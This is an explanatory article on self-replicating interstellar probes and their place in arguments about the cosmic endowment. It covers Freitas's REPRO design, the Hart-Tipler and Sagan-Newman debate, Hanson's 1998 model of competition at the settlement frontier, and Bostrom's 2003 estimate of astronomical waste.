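# Self-replicating probes in arguments about the cosmic endowment and astronomical waste

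## Self-replicating probes before 1998

A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, is a hypothetical uncrewed spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the material it finds where it lands and launches them to other stars. Scientists and engineers worked out the idea mainly between 1974 and 1983, while arguing about whether intelligent aliens exist. From the late 1990s, a small group of writers on the far future used the same machine, or something that does its job, to estimate the cosmic endowment, which is all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. The economist Robin Hanson modelled competition among interstellar colonists in 1998. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that value is wasted on an astronomical scale while those resources go unused. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg designed a probe and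 calculated what it would take to send one to every galaxy within reach. The probe became the assumed means of humanity's own expansion, and its first launch came to look decisive for everything afterwards.

### Von Neumann's constructor

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked what a machine would need in order to make another machine as complicated as itself. There seems to be a regress. A machine that builds from a plan needs a plan of itself, and if its offspring are to reproduce in turn they need the plan too, so the plan must apparently contain a plan of the plan, and so on without end. Von Neumann's way out was to use the plan twice, in two different ways:

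1. A constructor reads a coded description and builds whatever the description specifies out of the parts around it.
2. The description it reads is that of the machine itself, without the description attached. The result is a second machine with an empty slot where its plan should be.
3. A copying device duplicates the description symbol by symbol, without interpreting it.
4. The duplicate goes into the empty slot, and the second machine can now do everything the first one did.

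The description does not need to describe itself, because the copier duplicates it. Living cells similarly both read and copy their DNA.

Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, summarized the simplest version of a self-replicating machine, which exists on a flat grid of squares. Its body measures 80 by 400 squares, and its coded instructions form a tail 150,000 squares long. A more physical version works in a stockroom full of ready-made components. Freitas defended the stockroom by pointing out that humans also reproduce only where air, water and food are available. A self-replicating spacecraft would face a harder task because an asteroid is a poor source of ready-made components, and the spacecraft would have to carry far more descriptive information than any replicating machine built up to then.

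Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, found no evidence that von Neumann ever connected self-replication with interstellar travel, so they object to the term "von Neumann probe". They credit the idea to the computer scientist Michael Arbib, who in 1974 imagined machines that make themselves out of interstellar gas and reproduce each time they travel a set distance, so that a sphere of them spreads outward at constant density. Arbib also asked, "What if they start to mutate?", a question that has recurred in discussions of the idea since then.

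### From messenger to factory

The idea of sending probes to other stars is older. In 1960 the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell proposed that civilizations might make contact by sending automated messengers instead of radio signals. He argued that radio is the sensible medium if civilizations are about 10 light years apart, that a probe works best at around 100 light years, and that contact by either means is close to hopeless at 1,000. The probe would park in a promising planetary system, listen, and play back any artificial transmission it picked up. According to Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar flight, the inhabitants would then repeat the signal, confirming that they had heard the probe, and it would begin its message.

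Bracewell's probes do not reproduce, so the senders must build one spacecraft for every star. Freitas designed a probe that would avoid this by copying itself. He started from Daedalus, a British design study of the 1970s for a fusion-powered craft that would fly past Barnard's star without stopping. Freitas's craft, REPRO, has to stop, which raises its fuelled mass to 10.7 million metric tons, about 200 times that of Daedalus. It cruises at 12 per cent of the speed of light, reaches Barnard's star in some 50 years and goes into orbit around a small moon of a giant planet. It then lands SEED, a 443-ton package of mining, refining and assembling robots, on the moon. SEED grows into a factory of 346,000 tons over 500 years. The factory takes another 500 years to build one new REPRO, while balloon-borne plants extract the new craft's fusion fuel from the planet's atmosphere. The first copy therefore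 leaves about 1,000 years after the landing.

With only the machines it brought, SEED would need 390,000 years to build a starship. By first growing into a factory, doubling roughly every 50 years, it could build one in 1,000 years. Freitas calculated that if SEED grew for 1,000 years instead of 500, the resulting factory could in theory produce three starships every two years.

Armstrong and Sandberg later summarized this design as a 500-ton replicator with a replication time of 500 years. By "replicator" they mean the self-copying payload, not the rocket that carries it; the replicator in their own model weighs 30 grams. The 500-ton figure is about right, since SEED weighs roughly that much with its power supply and repair robots. The 500 years is the interval between copies once a factory is built, and doesn't include the five centuries spent building the factory.

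Freitas offered REPRO to show that a self-replicating probe was plausible, not as a blueprint, and he assumed a tenfold improvement on the manufacturing technology of his day. He estimated its cost at about 100 trillion dollars, a hundred times that of Daedalus, so it is worth building only if it and its descendants report on at least a hundred times as many systems. A companion study, *Comparison of reproducing and nonreproducing starprobe strategies for galactic exploration* (1980), found that self-replicating probes had the advantage over Bracewell's one-shot probes in searches of more than 1,000 stars, out beyond 100 light years. REPRO is a collection of different machines that can replicate only together, as a realistic self-replicating probe would be. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) criticizes the way people tend to imagine such a probe as a kind of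 metal bacterium.

### How copying outruns travel

Suppose a probe builds two copies of itself and sends each to a different unvisited star five light years away, where the copies do the same. After 38 rounds of doubling there are 2<sup>38</sup> probes, about 275 billion, which is more than the 250 billion stars in the Milky Way. At Freitas's pace, building two copies takes 1,500 years, and a flight of five light years at a tenth of the speed of light takes another 50, so the 38 rounds take about 59,000 years.

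That date for filling the galaxy cannot be right, because the Milky Way is some 100,000 light years across and even light could not cross it in that time. In 38 hops of five light years, no probe gets further than 190 light years from home, and a sphere of that radius holds only a few hundred thousand stars at most. Most of the copies would therefore have nowhere new to go long before the last doubling. From then on, the time needed to fill the galaxy depends on how fast the outer edge moves, which depends on the length of the hops. The arithmetic below is for a journey of 100,000 light years at a tenth of the speed of light, with a stop of 1,500 years after each hop.

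| Length of hop | Stops | Years in flight | Years spent copying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 light years | 20,000 | 1 million | 30 million | 31 million |
| 100 light years | 1,000 | 1 million | 1.5 million | 2.5 million |
| 1,000 light years | 100 | 1 million | 150,000 | 1.15 million |

When hops are short, stops take up nearly all the time, so faster copying would speed up expansion considerably. But a settled region has spare copies and can send some of them far ahead, past stars that others will reach anyway. The rate of expansion then depends mainly on flight speed, but the craft must still work after 10,000 years in space. Between galaxies, where a single hop covers millions of light years, a stop of 1,500 years adds very little to the total time.

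### Tipler's argument

Even 31 million years is short compared with the age of the galaxy, which is more than ten billion years. The astrophysicist Michael Hart had based an argument on this kind of gap in 1975. According to Gizmodo's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox II*, his hypothetical ships, travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, could cross the galaxy in 650,000 years without pauses or in two million years with them. Hart concluded that because no aliens are here, there are none in the galaxy. The physicist Frank Tipler gave the argument its best-known form in a 1980 paper, which also appeared in Catalan as Tipler (1981), *Els essers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* ("Intelligent extraterrestrial beings do not exist").

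Tipler assumed that humans are typical, so any species able to communicate by radio across interstellar distances would have rockets at least as good as ours and, within about a century, a self-replicating constructor of roughly human intelligence. He based the estimate of a century on the views of computer experts of his day. He thought humanity's rockets were good enough to start exploring the galaxy immediately, and that only the lack of suitable computers prevented it.

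Such probes would also be cheap. A fast nuclear-powered craft would cost trillions of dollars, mostly for fuel, but the launching species would not have to pay for one. It could send a replicator on a chemical rocket at 0.03 per cent of the speed of light. The replicator would reach a nearby star in some 10,000 years and build the fast craft there, from material that nobody at home could have used. Tipler estimated that each slow probe would cost under a billion dollars and thought that three would guard sufficiently against failure. Exploring the galaxy would therefore cost about three billion dollars, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme.

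A probe travelling at a twentieth of the speed of light covers five light years in 100 years. If it then spends another 100 years building copies, the frontier advances 0.025 light years a year and crosses the galaxy in four million years. If every generation uses the slow rockets, the crossing takes 300 million years, and Tipler based his argument on that larger number. The 100 years for building is optimistic compared with Freitas's thousand, but the argument holds with either figure.

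The argument depends mainly on the premise that one builder is enough. If a single group in a single civilization launches one machine that succeeds in copying itself, the copies would spread through the galaxy without further effort from the launchers, even if the launchers died out. Lack of interest, poverty or nuclear war could therefore explain the absence of aliens only if they stopped every such group before it launched a working probe. In a passage quoted in *Fermi and Lotka* (2018), Bostrom later cited Tipler for the same point, that one success would suffice to fill the whole universe. *Fermi and Lotka* argues against this on the grounds that probes would face the same hazards as living species, most of which never spread very far.

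Finally, Tipler argued that there are no probes in the Solar System, so no one else is out there. He admitted that their apparent absence is not conclusive, because a sufficiently advanced visitor could hide, but he thought this unlikely. Probes would probably have arrived when the Earth had only single-celled life and there was no one to hide from, and the asteroid belt should be full of their rubbish. If the visitors wanted to be noticed, they could hardly fail, since a replicator could put a Coca-Cola advertisement a thousand miles wide into orbit.

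Tipler also presented a short version of the argument to a wider audience of physicists in April 1981. One letter in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a page of readers' replies in Physics Today, welcomed it as a counterpoint to the claim that countless civilizations exist, a claim the letter's writers thought had been criticized too little. The argument's weakest assumption is that any radio-using species will soon have the constructor. Its claim that somebody would use the constructor is stronger, since that requires only one user in billions of years.

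### Sagan and Newman's reply

The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman answered Tipler in 1983 with "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence". As the title suggests, one of their objections was that Tipler's theory gave Earth the only civilization in the galaxy, and astronomers since Copernicus have learned to distrust any theory that gives Earth a special place. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* traces the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to their reply. The saying is too strong as a general rule, because absence is evidence when there was good reason to expect a trace. The two sides disagreed about whether we should expect one in this case.

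Their more interesting objection was that the probes would be too dangerous to build. If the probes multiply exponentially, one of them could turn the entire mass of the galaxy into copies of itself within two million years. According to *Cosmological thinking* (2010), Sagan and Newman concluded that any species clever enough to build such a machine would see the risk and refrain, which would explain the absence of probes.

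Tipler's probes were meant to make only the copies they needed and then explore, rather than go on to consume the galaxy. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* points out that Sagan and Newman assumed much faster replication than he did. The dispute is therefore about whether a built-in limit would hold through billions of copyings. Tipler had anticipated this concern and offered three answers. First, engineers could build the controlling program so deeply into the probe that a copy without it would not work at all. Second, the probes could found colonies of the launching species, and the colonists could destroy any probes that escaped control. Third, the launchers might not mind losing control, because Tipler regarded a machine of human intelligence as a person, and a civilization that had outgrown racism might accept it as an heir. This third answer drops the assumption that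 the probes must keep serving their launchers' purposes.

Keith Wiley, in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011), sides with Tipler's engineering answer and notes that a simple checksum, a number that reveals whether data has changed in copying, might be enough to keep any mutant probe from ever operating. Freitas had also designed against copying errors. Each SEED has six copies of its instructions, three of them buried on the far side of the moon, and the factory compares several before passing them on. He estimated that significant evolution by accidental error would take about a billion years, a hundred times longer than exploring the galaxy. For probes that deliberately exchange and recombine their instructions, his estimate fell to between one and ten million years, which would allow new species of machine to arise. Sagan and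 Newman's argument requires only one bad copy among billions, and none of this rules that out.

Their own conclusion has a similar weakness. For prudence to explain the silence, every civilization must be prudent, including every faction able to launch probes. That is much harder to believe if the galaxy has thousands or millions of civilizations, as Sagan was inclined to hope, than if it has three. The dispute remains unresolved, and *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) lists their other explanations: the aliens may have bypassed the Solar System on purpose because intelligence was evolving here, some of them may have built machines that hunt replicating probes, or settlement may spread by a slow diffusion that has not yet reached us.

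Both sides were trying to explain the lack of alien visitors, not advising humanity on what to do. Freitas and Tipler cited human rockets and prices to argue that if even we could nearly launch such a probe, older species certainly could. Tipler wrote that colonizing other stars improves a species' chances of outliving its own sun or a nuclear war, but he offered this as a motive that some aliens would have. Freitas's ethical questions were about whether a probe may use somebody else's planetary system. Later arguments extended the claim that one launch would be enough from aliens to humans, which required ideas that were not part of the alien debate.

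### Beyond the galaxy, and what it is worth

The debate of the 1980s stayed mostly inside the Milky Way, where distances are effectively fixed and a slow probe still arrives eventually. A slow probe sent to a distant galaxy may never reach it, because the expansion of space carries the galaxy away during the trip and no probe can travel faster than light. In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that this expansion is speeding up. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* points out that Tipler never wrote down a calculation that allowed for expansion, even though it acts as a drag on anything slower than light.

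Cosmologists keep track of such journeys with comoving distance, which they measure on an imaginary grid that stretches along with space. Galaxies stay at roughly fixed points on the grid, and by convention one unit on it equals one unit of ordinary distance today. If *a*(*t*) stands for the factor by which space has stretched by time *t*, a craft moving at speed *v* past the galaxies around it covers a comoving distance of

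*v* ∫ d*t* / *a*(*t*).

As the trip goes on, *a* grows, so the craft covers less distance on the grid each year. If space grows exponentially at a constant rate *H*, the sum never exceeds *v*/*H*, however long the trip lasts. For light leaving now, the limit is about 16 to 17 billion light years. At half the speed of light, the formula gives about half that radius, and so about an eighth of the volume. A craft that coasts gets less far than the formula gives, because expansion also slows it relative to the galaxies it passes. The reachable universe is the region that a craft leaving now could eventually reach. It shrinks every year as galaxies near its edge move permanently out of range.

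Later writers used expected value to work out what people should do about the part of the universe they could reach. The expected value of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives has an expected value of a thousand lives, the same as saving a thousand for certain. Insurance works on this principle. When a billion galaxies are at stake, a change in probability too small to measure can outweigh every certain benefit on Earth. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a discovery about what matters or a sign that the method should not be applied to such extreme cases.

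## Hanson's 1998 model of competition at the settlement frontier

Any estimate of what the reachable universe is worth must assume something about what settlers would do with it, and the people who launch the first craft may have little control over that. Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models this problem formally. In the model, colonists with different habits race outward, and no authority controls them all. Over a long enough time, selection at the frontier leaves the outermost colonies to whichever lineages spread fastest, whatever their founders wanted.

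Hanson wrote the 1998 paper to explain why the sky looks empty. He complained that astronomers who argued about aliens relied on their intuitions about society. Some assumed that life fills every niche, while others, including Sagan and Newman, expected long-lived civilizations to have outgrown expansion. Hanson wanted to derive the colonists' behaviour from stated assumptions instead, and he credited a comment by Carl Feynman with the idea that selection might determine that behaviour.

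Hanson calls whatever travels a "seed", and the star system or other resource-rich place where it lands an "oasis". The 1998 paper describes a seed by little more than its speed, its cost and its chance of surviving the flight. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), a non-technical chapter on the same model, allows a seed to be as small as a pollen grain or as large as a battleship. It might carry one mind or the information for building trillions, though Hanson rules out a giant starship with a human crew. A von Neumann probe would be one kind of seed, but Hanson did not design one, and his results do not depend on how a seed works inside.

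### One generation of settlement

A seed lands at an empty oasis and founds a colony, which grows for *s* years. By then the colony has resources *R* to spend on new seeds, after paying for a launching facility. Each seed costs *C*, so the colony can launch *R*/*C* of them. Many fail on the way, through breakdowns or collisions with dust, and *A* is the number that must leave for one to arrive. *A* rises with the distance flown and falls with what Hanson calls hardness, a seed's resistance to damage in flight. The number of seeds that arrive is therefore

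*G* = *R* / (*C* · *A*).

If the seeds fly a distance *x* at speed *v*, a generation takes *T* = *s* + *x*/*v* years, where *s* includes the time a seed needs to stop. The lineage advances at an average speed of *x*/*T*.

In Hanson's model, nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, which makes the cosmos a commons, a resource that anyone may take from. The first seed to land at an oasis gets it, and a seed that finds its target occupied is too weak to try another. Hanson thought property rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

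At the front, every oasis ahead is still empty. A lineage with *G* below 1 dies out. One with *G* above 1 multiplies and has seeds to spare, so it could launch a little sooner or fly a little further without dying out. Any branch that does so pulls ahead of the others. The frontier is therefore stable only when its lineages have no seeds to spare, with the largest *x*/*T* of any strategy for which *G* is at least 1.

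An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose a colony has *R* = (*s*/10)<sup>3</sup> units of resources after *s* years and each seed requires one unit. The colony can then build one seed after 10 years, eight after 20 or 27 after 30. Let *A* = *e*<sup>0.3*x*</sup>, with *x* in light years, so about a quarter of the seeds still in flight fail in each light year. All seeds fly at half the speed of light.

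Setting *G* to 1 gives the longest flight that a lineage can survive, *x* = 10 ln(*s*/10). Advancing one light year takes *T*/*x* = *s*/*x* + 1/*v*. Because *v* is fixed, the fastest lineage spends the fewest years growing per light year flown. That happens when ln(*s*/10) = 1, so *s* is 10*e*, or 27.2 years. The flight then covers 10 light years in 20 years, and the whole generation takes 47.2 years.

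| Years at each oasis | Seeds launched | Light years per flight | Years per generation | Speed of advance | Light years covered in 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 23.1 | 0.175*c* | 17,500 |
| 27.2 | 20 | 10 | 47.2 | 0.212*c* | 21,200 |
| 50 | 125 | 16.1 | 82.2 | 0.196*c* | 19,600 |

In every row, one seed per colony survives on average. Colonists who leave after 15 years can send so few seeds that they have to keep their flights short. Those who stay for 50 years can fly further, but growth has slowed by then and the extra distance does not make up for the wait. A lineage that averages two survivors per colony, and so doubles in number every generation, does best with a stay of 34 years and 40 seeds, and advances at only 0.184*c*. It will have vastly more descendants than the fastest lineage, but they will all be behind the fastest lineage's frontier.

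### Life at the front and behind it

Hanson's first result is that at any stable frontier, about one of the seeds a colony launches survives to replace it, whether the colony launches ten seeds or ten trillion. The same is true of plants, which scatter thousands of seeds for each one that grows up to replace the parent. When colonies grow enormously at the oases and launch many seeds, nearly all of those seeds are therefore lost between oases.

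These losses make hardness very valuable. If the risk per light year is constant, a seed that is twice as hard faces half the risk at every point, and *A* falls to its square root. In the example, a colony would need to launch only 4.5 such seeds instead of 20 to have one arrive, so it would gain by spending up to 4.5 times as many resources on each. The value of hardness rises steeply with the danger of the flight. If only one plain seed in a trillion survives, a colony would need to launch a trillion plain seeds to have one arrive, but only a million that are twice as hard or a thousand that are four times as hard.

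In Hanson's model, colonists do better to stay at each stop until their growth begins to slow. Suppose that a colony grows exponentially at a steady rate. Staying twice as long squares the number of seeds it can launch, which is just enough for some to survive a flight twice as long, so the years of growth per light year stay the same. But every stop also has a fixed overhead, such as slowing down and building the launcher, and fewer, longer stops spread that overhead over more distance. Because human growth rates have risen over history, Hanson concluded that colonists who followed frontier strategies would not leave the Solar System in earnest until that trend had reversed.

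Some seeds land by chance behind the front, where others have already taken many of the oases. Hanson models the behaviour of these stragglers as a game in which each colony values a landing by the descendants it can expect to have further on. Stragglers stay longer at each oasis, consider poorer ones, and put more resources into finding out which are still free. For a given seed hardness, they also launch more seeds, at lower speeds. Each generation falls further behind on average, but stragglers still do not settle down, because they inherit the preferences of ancestors who won by hurrying. They leave alone any resources that would give them less than a minimum growth rate. If launching seeds has slowed a colony's growth, the colonists who remain want to leave as soon as they can.

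The worked example cannot describe seeds behind the front because it assumes a constant risk per light year. Under that assumption, these seeds would always gain by flying past crowded oases to emptier ones, and none would ever land. Hanson noted that this result is nonsensical. For his model to work away from the front, the risk per light year must rise during the flight.

### The wildfire and the empty sky

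Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling to ash and leaves the slow-burning trunks standing. A reader of an internet mailing list asked what the kindling could be, since settlers would hardly destroy phosphorus atoms. Hanson (1999), in *Burning Cosmic Commons*, answered that the kindling is whatever lets a newly landed seed grow fastest. If seeds grew faster in comets than in asteroids, for example, a planetary system might end up with many asteroids and few comets. Large planets and stars would survive because they take too long to exploit, and anyone who stayed to use them would no longer be competing at the frontier.

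Hanson's model could explain why the sky looks untouched even if aliens are common. Colonists could have swept through the region long ago, leaving most of it unused and the occasional oasis, such as the Solar System, untouched. Tipler and the cosmologist John Barrow had predicted that colonists would exhaust everything they passed. Hanson cited a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which found that local matter blocked less than 1 per cent of each star's light.

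Hanson also listed ways to check the model. Astronomers should eventually see a distant "wall" of fresh settlement, and they should find fewer fast-growth resources nearby than natural processes should have produced. There should be abandoned mines and launchers, since the colonists had no reason to clean up. In the abstract he circulated in March 1998, Hanson also mentioned large numbers of crashed seeds. These predictions are useful but hard to test, because the wall could be very far away and nobody knows which resources would let an advanced colony grow fastest.

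A slower wave of colonists with different tastes could follow the first and use what it had left. Hanson said that neglecting such waves was perhaps the paper's most serious omission. He argued that his predictions might still hold if the second wave started from the same place and moved at well under 79 per cent of the first wave's speed. Volume grows with the cube of distance, and 0.79<sup>3</sup> is 0.49, so at any moment the second wave would have reached less than half the volume that the first had. This defence is limited because any given place stays quiet only until the next wave arrives, and in 1999 Hanson accepted that a third and a fourth might follow, until long-lasting life had filled everything.

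The 2008 chapter raises a greater difficulty, which is that a frontier colony could leave a few people behind with almost no loss of speed. They would give up the race, develop the oasis and perhaps resettle neighbouring ones. Hanson thought such behaviour likely because selection works only weakly against it, and he wrote that it would make the regions behind the front lively and full rather than dead and empty. He could suggest only that a combination of powerful weapons and hidden oases might reconcile this with the sky we see. *A Simple Model of Grabby Aliens* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) assumes that expanding civilizations change the appearance of the regions they control.

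The chapter weakens the model as an explanation of why we see no signs of aliens, but barely weakens its account of the settlement frontier. Later arguments about humanity's own expansion depend only on that account.

### Implications for a first launch

If humans launch first and meet no rivals, every colony will descend from the founders, but the colonies at the front may not share the founders' aims. In the example, a lineage that stays at each oasis for 50 years because it values something there falls 1,600 light years behind the fastest lineage in 100,000 years. If some branches lose the founders' desire to stay, they will fill the front and settle everything beyond it.

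The founders' aims have a better chance of surviving behind the front. Hanson assumes that defending even a moderately developed oasis takes fewer resources than crossing interstellar space to capture it. Colonists who stay put can therefore hold their oases for a very long time, and what they do there depends on the inclinations they happened to inherit from their frontier ancestors. He expects these inclinations to be somewhat arbitrary, because selection has done little to shape them. Founders who want their aims to survive should care about the settlers each colony leaves behind as well as the speed of its seeds.

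Leaving as early as possible is not best either. An early expedition has the advantage of growing first, but it risks being overtaken. In the 2008 chapter, Hanson notes that while the home system is still growing or innovating quickly, later expeditions will be richer and more advanced, and could overrun colonists who left without permission. A lead becomes hard to take back only when progress at home slows.

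This advice on timing is less secure than the results about the distant frontier. In 1998 Hanson offered it only to the extent that the earliest colonists behave like those at a mature front, and he acknowledged omitting, among other things, technological change and risk aversion at the start. Both matter a good deal. Losses average out across a front of billions of seeds, whereas a first expedition of three seeds may fail. The model also treats each oasis as a single colony, so it has no rival factions inside the Solar System. If a competitor is ready to launch, a faction that waits for growth to slow could lose the nearest oases for good. Sandberg later modelled a race between launchers directly.

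### Conditions for selection

According to Hanson, selection needs colonies that resemble their parents closely enough for a successful strategy to persist, enough variation for some colonies to be faster than others, and enough generations for the differences to add up. He claims only a chance of 5 per cent or more that his whole package of assumptions will apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years. He writes that he is neither praising this future nor warning against it.

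The number of generations depends on how far a seed can fly in one voyage. At 10 light years per voyage, crossing the 100,000 light years of the Milky Way takes 10,000 generations, which is ample time for small differences in speed to separate the lineages. Hanson's model has many generations because he assumes that no seed can reliably and quickly cross a million light years in one voyage. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes fly directly from one launching site to very distant galaxies, so they go through too few generations for selection to have much effect.

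Selection needs variation among colonists, and Hanson grants that a strong and stable central government could prevent it by keeping every colonist to nearly the same personality for a million years. The government would have to be in place when competitive colonization first became possible, because once a varied group of colonists is moving away fast enough, punishments and rewards from the centre arrive too late to affect them, and nobody can restore control. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, a later blog post, Hanson thinks it likely that humanity will form a strong world government within centuries and that this government will be tempted to ban interstellar colonization, because distant colonies could escape its rules on population and competition. A single lasting failure would undo the ban, as in Tipler's argument about aliens.

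In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi treats this kind of settlement as an example of an "evolutionary future", in which competition leads to a world that almost nobody would have chosen. He calls it "Malthusian space colonization" and lists three conditions that could each, in principle, prevent such futures: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. With a strong defensive advantage, a community could ignore its competitors because they could not conquer it.

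Hanson's colonists race at the settlement frontier even though defenders have an advantage, because they are competing for the empty oases ahead, which no one is there to defend. A secure colony can use its own star for art or happiness indefinitely, but meanwhile it loses its chance at unclaimed stars. To stop the race, people would need to agree on who gets the empty oases and be able to enforce that agreement across interstellar distances.

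### The handicap of caring about something else

Some writers call the extreme winners of such a race locusts. In Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), locusts are agents who only want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Critics of the pessimistic reading of Hanson reply that agents who care about happiness, art or justice could spread just as fast as locusts, and wait until the race is over to pursue what they value.

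The handicap might then be tiny. A probe that can rebuild an industrial economy from raw rock must carry a huge amount of technical and astronomical information. An instruction to create good lives in the future, or to obey later orders, adds very little to it. If the added instruction slows the probe by one part in a trillion, the probe falls only a hundredth of a light year behind over a journey of ten billion light years. Random differences in the spacing of stars would affect its progress much more.

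If there were always more space ahead, a faster civilization would eventually get in front of even a slightly slower one and close it in. Suppose that two civilizations start 10 light years apart and the slower one loses ground at a constant rate. In the direction away from its rival, the slower civilization gets about as far as the starting distance between them divided by its handicap. For a handicap of one part in a trillion, that is ten trillion light years, several hundred times the radius of the reachable universe, so the two would share almost all of the reachable universe evenly. For a handicap of 1 per cent, it is only 1,000 light years. If the faster seeds have to go around the slower civilization's settled region because they can find nowhere in it to land, the distance rises to about four million light years, not much further than the nearest large galaxy.

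The outcome therefore depends on whether patience slows a colonist by a trillionth or a hundredth. Carrying the extra instructions slows a colonist by almost nothing, but declining to burn resources might have a larger effect. Carlsmith imagines locusts who burn each galaxy as fast as possible to travel to the next one 1 per cent faster. People who want to live in galaxies could match that speed only by burning the galaxies they hoped to live in.

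Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* discusses the assumption that, when humans compete with AI systems that have different aims, any strategy one side could use to gain long-run influence has an analogue available to the other. Competition in Hanson's model may be an exception, because racing first and enjoying the results later is an analogous strategy only if the race leaves something to enjoy.

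Carlsmith also separates two problems that Hanson's title tends to combine. In the first, both sides would rather keep their galaxies than burn them, so the race leaves both worse off and an enforceable agreement would help them. In the second, locusts want to burn the galaxies and so have no reason to sign such an agreement.

### How much of the commons would burn

Neither the 1998 paper nor the 2008 chapter estimates what fraction of the resources the colonists would destroy. The equations are compatible with the destruction of most of them, as the title suggests, but equally with a race that uses up a few comets and some starlight in each system and leaves more than 99.9 per cent of the system's mass, including the star, for later arrivals. People who discuss the far future were still arguing about the fraction in 2026, and much of the argument concerned the energy needed to travel fast.

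In relativity, a craft of mass *m* has kinetic energy (*γ* − 1)*mc*<sup>2</sup>, where *γ* = 1/√(1 − *v*<sup>2</sup>/*c*<sup>2</sup>). This energy grows without limit as *v* approaches the speed of light, so a colonist can always spend more energy to go slightly faster. The fear that a race would consume everything is based on this. The table compares the extra energy used with the resulting gain on a flight of one million light years.

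| Speed | Kinetic energy, in units of *mc*<sup>2</sup> | Years behind a light signal on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9*c* | 1.3 | 111,000 |
| 0.99*c* | 6.1 | 10,100 |
| 0.999*c* | 21 | 1,000 |
| 0.9999*c* | 70 | 100 |

At the top of this range, each further nine takes about three times as much energy as the one before and saves a tenth as much time. A million one-ton probes travelling at 0.99*c* carry as much kinetic energy as the Sun gives off in about a second and a half. Even if only a millionth of the energy used to launch them reached the probes, the launches would take less than three weeks of the Sun's output. On these figures, racing for speed would leave nearly all of a star's energy unused.

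Stopping could take far more energy than starting. A craft that brakes by rocket has to carry its braking fuel at full speed, and the amount it needs depends on how fast the exhaust leaves the engine. To stop from 0.99*c*, a perfect rocket with exhaust at the speed of light would start braking with about 14 times its final mass. If the exhaust leaves at a tenth of the speed of light, the ratio is about 300 billion. A race at such speeds would then waste enormous resources, so the colonists would more likely fly more slowly or find a way to brake without fuel. The energy argument therefore depends on its assumptions about braking.

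Competitors could also spend their resources on numbers. Suppose that two powers each own half of one galaxy and want a second, empty one, which they will divide in proportion to what each spends on reaching it. If one power spends *a* and the other *b*, the first ends up with

(½ − *a*) + *a*/(*a* + *b*)

galaxies. When neither can gain by changing its spending, each spends a quarter of a galaxy, half of everything it owns. They split the new galaxy equally, as they would have done if both had spent next to nothing, and each ends up with three quarters of a galaxy instead of a whole one. Both could have launched at the highest useful speed and still wasted this much.

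The result depends on how much extra spending increases a power's share. If shares follow the tenth root of spending instead, doubling the effort barely changes the outcome, and each power spends only 5 per cent of what it owns. Spending has little effect if the first small probe to land can hold a whole system, but a strong effect if a larger fleet can arrive later and take it. Hanson assumes that a colony with a moderate head start can fight off invaders, which limits the value of a second fleet. But he also thinks that long-distance weapons able to destroy a colony might be economically feasible, and a power that feared them might spend heavily on sending more seeds to more places.

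## Bostrom's 2003 argument about the cost of delay

Hanson's colonists compete for resources that nobody is using yet, including the energy that other stars are already giving off. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives are lost while these resources go unused. Even by his most cautious estimate, delaying settlement of the nearby galaxies by one second prevents more lives than there have been people in all of history. He nevertheless argued that speed is almost unimportant, because a small change in the chance that settlement ever happens matters far more than when it happens.

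The argument has six steps:

1. Stars are using up energy that an advanced civilization could have used, and nobody can ever recover it.
2. Such a civilization could use the energy to support an enormous number of people with lives worth living.
3. When a good life that could have existed never does, that is a loss. The loss is equally great whenever the life would have taken place and however many other people there are.
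4. Every year of delay therefore costs an enormous amount of value.
5. There is also a risk that settlement never happens, which would cost nearly all of the value.
6. The delays that people can cause or prevent are tiny compared with the lifetime of a galaxy, so reducing the risk is worth far more than saving time.

Bostrom addressed this argument mainly to utilitarians, who hold that people should maximize total well-being. He thought people who value friendship, noble character or beauty should also accept it, as long as a substantial part of what they value keeps increasing with the number of people.

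### Lives per second

Bostrom restricted his estimate to the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Much more of the universe is within reach, but the larger the region, the less certain it is that no other civilization will have settled parts of it first. He assumed that the supercluster has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars and that computers built around a star could use its energy to perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second. Simulating a human brain takes at most about 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. The number of simulated people who could live at the same time is therefore

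10<sup>13</sup> × 10<sup>42</sup> / 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>38</sup>.

If each life lasts about a century, a century of delay prevents 10<sup>38</sup> lives. A century has 3.2 billion seconds, so each second of delay prevents about 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> lives, a figure Bostrom rounded to 10<sup>29</sup>.

The figure for computing power comes from a manuscript by Robert Bradbury on "Matrioshka brains", nested shells of computers that surround a star and run on its light. The figure is less extravagant than it looks, because the Sun gives off about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, enough to give each of the 10<sup>25</sup> people around a similar star about 40 watts, twice what a living brain uses. But most stars are much dimmer than the Sun, and the estimate also assumes that simulated people would have real experiences.

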